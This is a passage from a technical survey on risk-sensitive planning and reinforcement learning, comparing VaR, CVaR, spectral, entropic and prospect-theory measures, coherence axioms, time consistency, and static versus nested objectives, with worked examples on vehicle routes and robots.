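In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) point out that limiting the probability of harm is equivalent to limiting VaR. They consider such a limit suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as hitting an obstacle, but not for harms that vary in size. Wang and Chapman classify methods based on the probability of harm as risk-neutral, because a probability is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the harm occurs and 0 otherwise.

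Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages the returns over the whole of the worst fraction $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z)=\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

On the fast route, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 1% that crash and another 4% that return 100. The 5% CVaR is therefore

$$\frac{0.01\times(-2000)+0.04\times100}{0.05}=-320$$

For continuous distributions, CVaR is the average of the returns below VaR. Applying that definition here would wrongly give −2,000, because the only return below the VaR of 100 is the crash. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) notes that discrete outcomes need a different definition, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the measure to cover them.

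The same two researchers had earlier found a more convenient form. In terms of returns, the formula from *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z)=\max_b\left\{b-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(b-Z,0)\bigr]\right\}$$

Here $b$ is a trial threshold, and the formula subtracts from it the average shortfall below $b$, multiplied by $1/\tau$. The threshold that gives the highest result is the VaR. With $b$ at 100, the average shortfall on the fast route is 0.01 × 2,100 = 21, so the result is 100 − 20 × 21 = −320. With $b$ at 0, the result is −400. A planner can search for the threshold and the best decision together, without calculating the VaR first. When the designer represents uncertainty by a list of sampled scenarios, the problem often becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

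Spectral risk measures use the whole distribution but give worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones:

$$\int_0^1\phi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

The weights $\phi(u)$ never increase as $u$ moves from the worst outcomes to the best, and they integrate to 1. CVaR is the special case with a weight of $1/\tau$ on the worst fraction and zero on the rest. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, use the fact that every spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The mean is the CVaR at 100%, so one simple spectral measure is a mix of the mean and CVaR:

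$$(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[Z]+w\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z)$$

Buchak's rule with linear utility and squared probabilities is also spectral, with $\phi(u)=2(1-u)$.

Cumulative prospect theory scores gains and losses separately:

$$\int_0^\infty w^+\bigl(P(u^+(Z)>z)\bigr)\,dz-\int_0^\infty w^-\bigl(P(u^-(Z)>z)\bigr)\,dz$$

The functions $u^+$ and $u^-$ give the value of gains and the pain of losses, while $w^+$ and $w^-$ distort their probabilities. In a common version, $u^+$ and $u^-$ raise the size of the gain or loss to the power 0.88, losses count 2.25 times as much as equal gains, and a 1% chance of a loss is weighted as about 4%. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the general formula includes VaR and CVaR as special cases when returns are continuous.

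Finally, the worst-case rule scores a policy by its lowest possible return. The table applies all of these measures to the two routes. The prospect-theory scores use a return of zero as the reference point and are in units of value, so they are comparable only with each other.

| Measure | Setting | Fast route | Slow route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | | 79 | 70 | Fast |
| Mean minus variance | $\lambda$ = 0.001 | 35 | 70 | Slow |
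| Mean minus standard deviation | $k$ = 0.1 | 58 | 70 | Slow |
| Entropic | $\alpha$ = 0.001 | 31 | 70 | Slow |
| VaR | 5% | 100 | 70 | Fast |
| Limit on crash probability | 5% | Allowed, mean 79 | Allowed, mean 70 | Fast |
| CVaR | 5% | −320 | 70 | Slow |
| Mean and 5% CVaR | $w$ = 0.5 | −120.5 | 70 | Slow |
| Spectral | $\phi(u)=2(1-u)$ | 58 | 70 | Slow |
| Prospect theory | As above | −19 | 42 | Slow |
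| Worst case | | −2,000 | 70 | Slow |

If the crash probability fell to 1 in 10,000 and the settings stayed the same, only the worst-case rule would still choose the slow route.

### The coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Majumdar and Pavone carry the idea over to robots by imagining an agency that makes each robot's owner deposit enough money to cover what the robot might cost. For a score $\rho$ applied to returns, the properties are:

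- Monotonicity: if $X$ returns at least as much as $Y$ whatever happens, then $\rho(X)\ge\rho(Y)$.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount $c$ to the return adds $c$ to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
- Superadditivity: $\rho(X+Y)\ge\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$. Two robots together should not need a larger deposit than the same two robots apart, because one may do well when the other does badly. For costs the inequality reverses, so most papers call the property subadditivity.

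| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Superadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, worst case, CVaR, spectral | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean minus variance | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mean minus standard deviation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| VaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prospect theory, as above | Yes | No | No | No |

Majumdar and Pavone also say that the variance penalty fails translation invariance. That appears to be a slip, since adding a sure amount raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

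The most serious defect in a risk measure is a lack of monotonicity, because using the measure can then lead to rejecting an option that is never worse than the alternative. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, a robot chooses between two controllers whose costs depend on which of four equally likely disturbances occurs.

| | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 2 | Disturbance 3 | Disturbance 4 | Mean cost | Variance |
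|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Second controller | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.75 | 0.69 |

The first controller has a lower cost than the second under one disturbance and the same cost under the others. But with a penalty of 1 per unit of variance, its risk-adjusted cost is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, so the robot picks the second. The first controller's low best-case cost counts against it by widening the spread. A penalty of 1 per unit of standard deviation leads to the same mistake. The robot chooses correctly when the variance penalty is below about 0.44, so a designer who uses a variance penalty should check for dominated choices at the chosen weight.

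VaR is not superadditive. When six vehicles take the fast route, each has a 5% VaR of 100, and these add up to 600. But if crashes are independent, the chance of at least one is 5.9%, so the 5% VaR of the combined return is −1,500. A safety team that approved each vehicle by its own VaR would miss a loss that the fleet will suffer on about one day in 17.

VaR also ignores how bad the worst cases are, so an optimiser can improve the score by making them worse. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which a robot that minimises VaR accepts a 20% chance of a cost of 10 billion, instead of a 20% chance of a cost of 3, to reduce a moderate cost from 2 to 1.99. Training on VaR does not always have this effect. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) trained trading policies on real S&P 500 options and compared them with delta hedging, a standard rule for offsetting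 price movements. Policies trained on VaR for the worst 5% of cases improved it by only 0.5 points on average, but improved CVaR at the same level by 1.9 points. Policies trained on CVaR improved CVaR by 2.5 points on average. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014.

Positive homogeneity is more debatable, because an operator may reasonably consider one accident with two victims more than twice as bad as an accident with one. Majumdar and Pavone defend it on the grounds that multiplying every cost by the same number only changes the currency, but doubling the number of people hurt is not a change of units. The entropic measure can express the operator's view. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, two vehicles on the fast route that crash independently score about 62 together, but two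 that always crash together score about −305. The 5% CVaR is −640 in both cases, because the worst 5% of days includes every crash either way. The CVaR does distinguish the two cases for larger fleets: 100 vehicles score −32,000 if they all crash together and about 2,760 if they crash independently. Coherence therefore doesn't guarantee that a measure responds to every danger the operator cares about.

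Coherent measures also suit designers who don't trust their probabilities, because every coherent score equals the lowest expected return over some set of alternative probability distributions. For the 5% CVaR, the set includes every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the designer estimated. The lowest expected return comes from raising the crash probability from 1% to 20%, which gives 0.2 × (−2,000) + 0.8 × 100 = −320, the score found above. The 5% CVaR therefore gives some protection against underestimating a known danger, but none against a failure that the model leaves out, because 20 times zero is zero.

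Majumdar and Pavone add two more axioms. One requires returns with the same distribution to have equal scores. The other requires that when two returns always rise and fall together, the score of their sum equals the sum of their scores, since neither offsets the other. Only spectral measures satisfy all six axioms, and Majumdar and Pavone recommend these measures for robots. They acknowledge that the axioms about combining risks may make little sense for some low-level tasks. For example, a humanoid robot cannot treat keeping its body upright and keeping its gaze on a target as separate tasks.

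### How each measure does on the Allais test

The Allais test and the coherence axioms assess different properties of a risk measure. The table shows when each measure gives the two standard Allais patterns. Prizes are in millions of dollars for lotteries A to D and in thousands of dollars for E to H.

| Measure | A over B, D over C | E over F, H over G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Never | Never |
| Mean minus variance | Never | Never |
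| Mean minus standard deviation | $k$ between 0.3230 and 0.3285 | $k$ between 0.125 and 0.166 |
| Entropic | Never | Never |
| 5% VaR | No, ties in both pairs | No, E and then a tie |
| 5% CVaR | No, A and then a tie | No, E and then a tie |
| Mean and 5% CVaR | $w$ between 0.66 and 1 | $w$ between 0.0625 and 1 |
| Spectral, $\phi(u)=2(1-u)$ | No, B and D | No, E and G |
| Prospect theory, as above | No, B and D | Yes |
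| Worst case | No, A and then a tie | No, E and then a tie |

Under the variance penalty, lottery A scores 1 and lottery B scores $1.39-1.4579\lambda$, so choosing A requires $\lambda$ above 0.27. Lottery C scores $0.11-0.0979\lambda$ and lottery D scores $0.50-2.25\lambda$, so choosing D requires $\lambda$ below 0.18. No weight meets both conditions. Between 0.18 and 0.27, B scores higher than A and C scores higher than D, which violates the independence axiom in the opposite direction from most people who violate it in Allais's problem. This happens because replacing the 89% chance of $1 million with nothing puts the $5 million prize further from the mean, so the penalty is larger for D than for B.

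The standard deviation grows more slowly than the variance. Moving from A to B adds 1.207 to it, and moving from C to D adds 1.187, so the penalty rises by almost the same amount in both cases. Only a very narrow range of weights therefore gives the Allais choices in the first problem, and a designer would not choose a weight in that range except by accident.

The entropic measure never produces either pattern because it ranks lotteries exactly as expected exponential utility does. Its rankings still satisfy independence even if a designer raises $\alpha$ until the system accepts almost no risk.

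Under the 5% CVaR, A scores 1 and B scores 0.8, but C and D both score 0 because neither pays anything in its worst 5% of cases. This tie violates independence, which requires anyone who strictly prefers A to B to strictly prefer C to D as well. Changing the percentile doesn't produce the full Allais pattern of A over B and D over C, but adding the mean to the measure does, because D has a higher mean than C. With weight $w$ on the CVaR and $1-w$ on the mean, B scores $1.39-0.59w$, which is below A's score of 1 if $w$ is above 0.66, and D beats C for any $w$ below 1.

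Rank-based measures such as CVaR satisfy a weaker version of independence, which *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) calls comonotonic independence. If two policies have returns that rise and fall together, and the operator replaces half of each return with half of a third that also rises and falls with them, the ranking of the two policies stays the same. The ordinary axiom concerns a coin toss that decides whether a third policy replaces each of them entirely, and under these measures the coin toss can change the ranking. *Optimal risk allocation in a market with non-convex preferences* (2015) cites the Allais paradox as one reason for the growing interest in this family. But some measures in the family, such as the spectral measure in the table, do not produce the Allais choices.

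A measure that produces the Allais choices between prizes may not produce the matching choices about a crash either. When a storm is likely, the operator switches to the fast route. A mix of the mean and 5% CVaR doesn't reproduce this switch for any weight $w$, and if $w$ is between about 0.0220 and 0.0226, it switches away from the fast route instead. The variance penalty never reproduces the operator's choices. A designer who wants to copy those choices has to test the measure on the routes themselves.

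Being sensitive to risk and producing the Allais choices are therefore different properties. The entropic measure is cautious and never produces the Allais choices. The prospect-theory objective produces them in the second problem, but it is risk-seeking when it gives a 1% chance of winning 100 the same value as a sure 3.7. An operator who only wants protection against crashes does not need an objective that violates the independence axiom. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) describes this axiom as reasonable for choosing routes.

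### Penalising the tail or the whole spread

The choice between CVaR and a variance penalty often makes no difference. If returns are normally distributed, the 5% CVaR is the mean minus about 2.06 standard deviations. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that an investor with normally distributed losses who must earn a given average return will choose the same portfolio by minimising CVaR, VaR or variance, as long as the return requirement is binding. The measures lead to different choices when large deviations from the mean are more likely in one direction than the other, as they usually are when a disaster is possible.

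Suppose a lucky route returns 70 on 99 trips out of 100 and 2,170 on the other. Its variance is 43,659, the same as the fast route's. With $\lambda$ at 0.001 it scores 47, so a planner that penalises variance chooses the slow route's sure 70, even though the lucky route never returns less. The 5% CVaR of the lucky route is 70, compared with −320 for the fast route. Wang and Chapman make the same point about flood control, where water levels above the mean do more harm than levels below it. They recommend CVaR for designing stormwater systems and reject the variance penalty. Gagne and Dayan add that the lower tail contains the outcomes that matter for survival, and criticise prospect theory for lacking coherence.

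Process engineers have good reasons to prefer variance as a measure of risk. In a factory, a deviation in either direction can put a product outside its specification, so it is appropriate to penalize both directions alike. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* that practitioners in manufacturing want a single interpretable parameter, and that variance corresponds directly to what engineers already call process variability. Variance also does not require a model of the whole return distribution. In a case study of superconductor manufacturing, their method reduced the variability of the current the material can carry by 74% and the standard deviation of the return by 63%.

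These results show that a variance penalty can make a process steadier, which is what the factory needs, but they don't show how well it prevents rare disasters. The method penalises a proxy for the variance of returns, based on how much the system's estimates of future reward fluctuate during learning. A rare crash that never occurs in training would not affect those estimates.

The main complaint about CVaR is that it ignores most of the distribution. If the fast route's best 95% of trips returned 200 instead of 100, its 5% CVaR would still be −320. Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib (2026), in *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk*, call CVaR inherently pessimistic for this reason and prefer measures that give some weight to every part of the distribution. They compare a plan that invests in protection with one that skips it:

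| Plan | Returns | Mean | 10% CVaR | Spectral, $\phi(u)=2(1-u)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 20 with probability 0.99, −110 otherwise | 18.7 | 7 | 17.4 |
| Unprotected | 40 with probability 0.90, −100 otherwise | 26.0 | −100 | 13.4 |

CVaR and the spectral measure both choose the protected plan. If the unprotected plan's good result rises from 40 to 50, its spectral score becomes 21.5, enough to change the choice, but its 10% CVaR stays at −100 and would stay there even if the good result were a million. Ignoring a gain of that size is hard to defend if the returns are money, but if −100 stands for deaths, an operator may want a measure that profit on other days cannot change.

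Experiments give only limited support to the criticism that CVaR is too pessimistic. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) compared its own objective, which smoothly reweights the whole distribution, with nine others on two simulated maze tasks. Its objective did best on both, and the paper suggests that CVaR can become too conservative. But on the maze with teleporters, agents trained with CVaR reached the goal in 54% of attempts on average, compared with 44% for the entropic measure and 38% for the plain mean. CVaR's results varied widely between training runs, however, and an agent that reaches the goal more often does not necessarily avoid disasters better.

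A weighted average of the mean and CVaR addresses much of the complaint, because it rises whenever any part of the distribution improves. It also still satisfies the coherence axioms. However, the result depends heavily on the weight. On the fast route, the mean is 79 and the 5% CVaR is −320, so a weight of just 2.3% on CVaR is enough to make the slow route score higher.

One vehicle may need more than one measure of risk. Wang and Chapman suggest penalising the variance of a car's distance from its intended path during ordinary driving, where drifting left is as bad as drifting right. In a collision, they consider it more important to penalise the maximum force on passengers.

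The choice also depends on how easy each measure is to explain and compute. An operator can understand "the average of the worst 5% of trips" more easily than the entropic measure's exponential parameter. Panda and colleagues object that this parameter has no direct interpretation in terms of variance, and that the numbers can grow exponentially and cause errors. But a planner can optimise the entropic measure using only the current state, whereas CVaR generally requires information about the past. Wang and Chapman describe simulations of a stormwater system in which the entropic calculation took 10 minutes and the CVaR calculation took 136 hours on the same number of processor cores, though the code was not designed for speed.

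## Keeping the objective consistent over time

Most risk measures other than the entropic measure can rank one plan highest at the start of a run and a different plan highest halfway through. The designer then has to decide which ranking the system should follow.

### The Bellman equation

Planners rarely compare policies one by one, because there are too many. A task with 20 states, 10 steps and two actions has more than $10^{60}$ policies that choose by state and step. Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s gave planners a shortcut, now called the Bellman equation:

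$$V(x)=\max_a\Bigl\{r(x,a)+\gamma\sum_y p(y\mid x,a)\,V(y)\Bigr\}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the best expected return from state $x$, and $p(y\mid x,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $x$ to state $y$. The planner solves the last step first and works backwards, so it only compares single actions. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives conditions under which the equation also has a unique solution for endless runs with discounting. Taking the best action in each state is then optimal.

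The equation works because the average has two properties. First, the overall average is the average of the branch averages, weighted by the branches' probabilities, so improving the plan in one branch always improves the whole plan, as the independence axiom requires. Second, reward already collected adds the same amount to every option, so the planner can ignore it. CVaR has only the second property, and square-root utility has only the first, which is why the delivery vehicle's best choice at the depot depended on what it had already earned.

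### A plan that changes after a coin toss

Suppose a policy's score is half its mean return plus half the average of its worst 50% of returns. The run starts with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the run ends with a return of −10. If it lands heads, the policy chooses between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 18.

| When the planner decides | Plan after heads | Mean | Average of worst 50% | Score |
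|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Sure 5 | −2.5 | −10 | −6.25 |
| Before the toss | Gamble | −0.5 | −10 | −5.25 |
| After heads | Sure 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After heads | Gamble | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

Before the toss, tails accounts for the entire worst half of outcomes, so the choice after heads affects only the mean, which is higher for the gamble. After heads, a planner that considers only future outcomes applies the score to the heads branch alone. The gamble's possible 0 is now in the worst half, so the sure 5 scores higher.

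*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) gives several equivalent definitions of the missing property, time consistency. According to one, if a plan will score at least as well as another at the next step, whatever happens before then, it must also score at least as well now. The example violates this condition because the plans tie after tails and the sure 5 is better after heads, yet the gamble scores higher before the toss.

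A designer can ask the operator what the system should do after heads. If the operator still wants the gamble, the system needs a static objective, which applies the measure once, to the return of the whole run. The system must then be resolute, meaning that it keeps to its original plan. If the operator wants the sure 5, a nested objective, which applies the measure again at every step, is a closer fit.

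### Static objectives: adding the collected reward to the state

Planners can optimise a static measure if the state includes the reward collected so far. Wang and Chapman trace the general idea back to at least 1977, and Bäuerle and Ott applied it to CVaR in 2011. Their method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is an ordinary expectation once the threshold $b$ is fixed:

1. Choose a trial threshold $b$.
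2. Add to the state the gap between $b$ and the reward collected so far.
3. Give no reward until the run ends, then subtract any shortfall below $b$.
4. Work backwards with the Bellman equation to find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall.
5. Subtract $1/\tau$ times that shortfall from $b$, where $\tau$ is the worst fraction that CVaR averages. Repeat for other thresholds and keep the best result.

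For the mixed score in the coin example, the quantity to maximise is

$$\tfrac12 b+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tfrac12 Z-\max(b-Z,0)\bigr]$$

With the threshold $b$ at 0, the gamble scores −5.25 and the sure option scores −6.25. With $b$ at 5, the gamble scores −6.5 and the sure option scores −6.25. The highest score is −5.25, so the planner chooses the gamble and a threshold of 0. After heads, neither option can fall below 0, so the planner compares half of each option's mean, which is 4.5 for the gamble and 2.5 for the sure option, and still chooses the gamble. A planner that chose a new threshold after heads would pick 5 and switch to the sure option.

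The method optimises exactly what the operator asked for, and *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses a similar approach for VaR. However, the problem to be solved is much larger, because the gap can take any value in a continuous range. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, identify two further drawbacks. First, a learning system gets no feedback until the run ends. Second, in an endless run with discounting, the final reward never arrives, so repeated updates shrink any bounded starting guess to zero and every policy looks equally good. The method converges to the right answer only from a restricted set of starting guesses.

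Some designers instead have the agent learn the whole distribution of returns and choose the action with the best CVaR at every step. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Lim and Malik that such methods optimise neither the static nor the nested objective.

### How a popular method failed

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the current risk level instead of the collected reward. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a planner can divide it into a manageable grid. Their method starts from a valid formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy:

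$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z)=\min_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\tau\zeta_s/p_s}(Z\mid s)$$

Chow and colleagues used an imaginary adversary who can replace the true probability $p_s$ of each next state with $\zeta_s$, up to a maximum of $p_s/\tau$. If the adversary doubles a state's probability, the risk level in that state also doubles. The planner chooses the best action for each state and risk level before the adversary minimises over $\zeta$. Many researchers adopted this method, and one group applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

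Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the decomposition can fail however fine the grid is. In their counterexample, a run begins in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the score is the average of the worst 50% of returns. State 2 pays 10. State 1 offers a choice between 0 for certain and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. The sure 0 gives a score of 0, and the gamble gives −14. The method computes a score of 4, which no policy can achieve.

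The error comes from letting the adversary choose first. The method picks the gamble if the adversary puts more than 60% probability on state 1, and the sure 0 if the adversary puts less. The adversary's best choice is exactly 60%, which gives a value of 4. A real system has to commit to one policy first, and the adversary can then choose the worst probabilities for it.

Hau and colleagues confirmed that the formula still works for evaluating a fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level, and that a similar split works for optimising VaR. Methods that include the reward collected so far in the state are unaffected.

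Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to contradictory requirements on the risk level. In their version of the counterexample, the policy takes the safe action in state 1 only if the risk level there is 0.5 or lower. But that action's returns make up the entire worst half of the returns, so a correct evaluation must put all the probability on state 1, which raises its risk level to 1. No risk level meets both requirements, so the method misses the true worst half. Godbout and Durand prove that this kind of error can only raise a policy's score, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

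They also show that one policy based on risk levels cannot always serve every operator. In their example, the action required in state 1 at a risk level of 0.5 is different for each of three starting CVaR levels (25%, 50% and 75%). They recommend training a separate policy for each target level.

### A reward at every step

Muni and colleagues remove the delay in feedback from Bäuerle and Ott's approach. At each step, the system receives a reward equal to the shortfall before the step minus the shortfall after it. Over a run, these rewards add up to the initial shortfall minus the final one. The initial shortfall is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies at each threshold does not change.

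Suppose a robot's threshold is −10, it has already lost 5 points, and it enters a crater that costs another 10. Without discounting, it immediately receives −5, the amount by which it has fallen below the threshold. The planning algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the possible gaps between the threshold and the collected reward into a grid.
2. For every state, gap and action, add the step's change in shortfall to the discounted value of what follows.
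3. Repeat until the values stop changing. They now converge from any bounded starting guess.
4. Find the starting threshold with the best CVaR at the chosen level, then follow the policy while tracking the gap.

One calculation covers every CVaR level, because the level affects only the best starting threshold. This does not contradict Godbout and Durand's result, which concerns policies that track risk levels. A system that learns from experience can also use each observed step to update every gap on the grid, since the reward determines how each gap changes.

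Rounding the gap up or down gives upper and lower bounds on the best achievable CVaR, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the tail gets smaller. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 5% CVaR, the error can be up to 1,980 times the grid spacing. In a simulated terrain with craters, the policies took longer routes and entered fewer craters as the CVaR level fell. Muni and colleagues tested only problems small enough to store every value in a table.

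### Rank-based scores over long runs

Mirzanejad and colleagues propose a method for static scores that weight returns by rank, including CVaR and spectral measures:

1. Summarise the future returns from each state by a few averages, such as those of the best and worst halves.
2. Working backwards, pool the averages of the possible next states for each action, sort them, and summarise them again. Keep the action with the best weighted score.
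3. Calculate the full distribution of returns for the resulting policy.
4. Try changing one action at a time, and keep a change only if it improves the score from the start of the run. Then repeat with a finer summary.

The second step makes the same mistake as the planner that looks only ahead. In the coin example, it summarises the sure option as (5, 5) and the gamble as (18, 0). The score weights the best half by 0.25 and the worst half by 0.75, so the gamble scores 4.5 and the step picks the sure 5. The fourth step would correct this, but it changes one action at a time, so it can miss an improvement that requires several changes at once.

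The method also calculates how far its policy could be from the best one, but this guarantee formally covers only the simplified problem in the second step. In a betting game where a lower cost is better, the calculated gap was practically zero for a policy whose worst 20% of cases cost 95 on average. Never betting costs the same, and an older method had reached 91.8. Mirzanejad and colleagues did better in an inventory problem, where their tail cost was 3.4% below the best earlier result. A designer can use the method to find candidate policies but should not treat the calculated gap as proof of safety.

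### Nested objectives

A nested objective keeps the backward recursion and replaces the average with a risk measure $\rho$:

$$V_t(x)=\max_a\,\rho\bigl[r(x,a)+V_{t+1}(X')\bigr]$$

where $X'$ is the random next state. The planner proceeds as follows:

1. Set the value after the last step to zero.
2. Go back one step. For each action, list the possible next states with their probabilities, and add the immediate reward to the value of each.
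3. Apply the risk measure to that list.
4. Store the best action and its score, then repeat from the second step.

In the coin example, the planner gives heads a value of 5 and then scores an even chance of −10 or 5 at −6.25. It takes the sure 5 and never changes its plan, but it gives up the plan that scored −5.25 when evaluated from the start. The designer can also vary the measure over time. *Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a saver who tolerates less uncertainty as retirement approaches.

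The main drawback of a nested score is that it does not describe the tail of the total return. If an operator replaces the vehicle after every crash, 100 independent trips on the fast route have a static 5% CVaR of about 2,760. The nested 5% CVaR is −32,000 if the planner applies the measure at every trip, and about −12,800 if the planner applies it once every ten trips. The score of −32,000 is the same as the static score of 100 vehicles that always crash together. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) notes that the score depends in the same way on how often an investor adjusts a portfolio.

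Static and nested objectives can lead to different decisions. With a crash probability of 1 in 1,000, 100 fast trips have a static score of about 7,700, higher than the slow route's 7,000. Their nested score is only 5,800, so a planner using the nested objective takes the slow route. A designer who chooses a nested objective should therefore set the tail fraction and the step length together.

Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, note that among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of returns, only the mean and the worst case give a nested objective that agrees with the static one. They instead start from a given policy and build measures that make it optimal at every step. These measures compare the policy with each alternative only in the cases where the alternative does no better.

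Almost any policy can pass this test. In the coin example, if the given policy takes the sure 5, the measure evaluates the gamble only on the outcome where it pays 0, so the sure 5 wins. If the given policy takes the gamble, the measure evaluates the sure 5 only on the outcome where the gamble would have paid 18, so the gamble wins. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their measures depend on the policy. Their result is useful for understanding time consistency, but time consistency in this sense is not evidence that a policy is safe.

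### The entropic measure

With the entropic measure, the static and nested objectives are the same. *Distributional Deep Hedging* cites a proof that, under standard conditions, no other family of measures that depend only on the distribution of returns is time-consistent. To see why the entropic measure works, write $\rho$ for the measure with parameter $\alpha$, and $\rho_y$ for the same measure applied after the run has reached state $y$. By definition, $e^{-\alpha\rho_y(Z)}$ is the average of $e^{-\alpha Z}$ from $y$ onwards. Averaging these averages gives the overall average, so

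$$\rho\bigl(\rho_y(Z)\bigr)=-\frac1\alpha\ln\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\alpha Z}\mid y\bigr]\Bigr]=\rho(Z)$$

Without discounting, the algorithm is:

1. Set the value after the last step to zero.
2. Working backwards, score each action by $r(x,a)-\frac1\alpha\ln\sum_y p(y\mid x,a)\,e^{-\alpha V(y)}$.
3. Keep the best action and its score in each state.

In the coin example, the planner prefers the gamble if $\alpha$ is below about 0.115 and the sure 5 if $\alpha$ is above that, both before the toss and after heads.

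The entropic measure's drawback is that its parameter $\alpha$ is hard to interpret, and discounting complicates it further. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the effective parameter at step $t$ is $\alpha\gamma^t$, so the planner has to keep track of the step number. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, the effective parameter falls to 37% of its original value after 100 steps. If the designer keeps $\alpha$ fixed in a discounted recursion, the result is a nested objective that differs from the entropic measure of the discounted total.

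Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, use the entropic measure as a route to more familiar ones. As $\alpha$ changes, the best policy changes only at certain values, so a planner can compute the complete, finite set of best policies. The entropic scores also give a lower bound on CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z)\ \ge\ \max_{\alpha>0}\Bigl\{\rho(Z)+\frac{\ln\tau}{\alpha}\Bigr\}$$

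Marthe and colleagues warn that such bounds are less accurate when extreme returns are more likely. On the fast route, the bound is about −1,510, while the actual 5% CVaR is −320. A designer can instead calculate the CVaR of each policy in the set. The best of these may still be worse than the optimal policy, whose choices can depend on the reward already collected.

### CVaR of each step's cost

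Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, apply CVaR to a different uncertainty. Their systems cannot observe their own state exactly. A robot may not know, for example, whether it is next to an obstacle. The method has four steps:

1. Represent the robot's belief about its state by a weighted sample of possible states.
2. For each action, calculate the immediate cost in every sampled state.
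3. Average the worst fraction of those costs.
4. Give the result to an ordinary planner, which minimises the expected total.

This optimises the expected sum of the tail costs at each step, and any planner built to optimise averages can use it. Pariente and Indelman compared it with expected cost and nested CVaR in four simulated tasks, with 500 runs per configuration. The table gives the average number of dangerous encounters for one of the two planners they used.

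| Task | Expected cost | Nested CVaR | CVaR of each step's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with obstacles | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing an object | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Pursuit with danger zones | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Pac-Man | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The new method greatly reduced danger in two tasks, but nested CVaR did slightly better in both. In the pushing task, the new method had the fewest collisions but reached the goal in only 33% of runs, compared with 64% for expected cost and 71% for nested CVaR. Pariente and Indelman tuned every planner to minimise the new method's objective, which may have favoured it.

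However, the method does not control the tail of the total return, and it can underestimate the danger when bad steps tend to occur together. It also ignores risks that come from future chance events rather than from uncertainty about the present. If there is a 1% probability that hidden ice already on the road will make the vehicle crash, the 5% CVaR of the fast route's return is −320 and the planner takes the slow route. If the designer instead models the same 1% crash risk as bad luck after departure, the planner averages over it, scores the fast route at 79 and takes it.

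## Training a policy on rare outcomes and human comparisons

Most of the methods so far assume that the designer knows the probability of each outcome. A learning system has to estimate these probabilities from trial runs, where a rare disaster seldom appears. Some systems also learn their objective from people's choices, and can mistake people's caution about a small probability for a strong dislike of the outcome.

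### How many runs the tail needs

The fast route crashes on 1% of trips, so the chance that $n$ independent trips include at least one crash is $1-0.99^n$. It reaches 95% at 299 trips. Estimating the crash rate takes far more. To come within a tenth of the true rate $p$ with 95% confidence, the designer needs about

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{0.1^2\,p}$$

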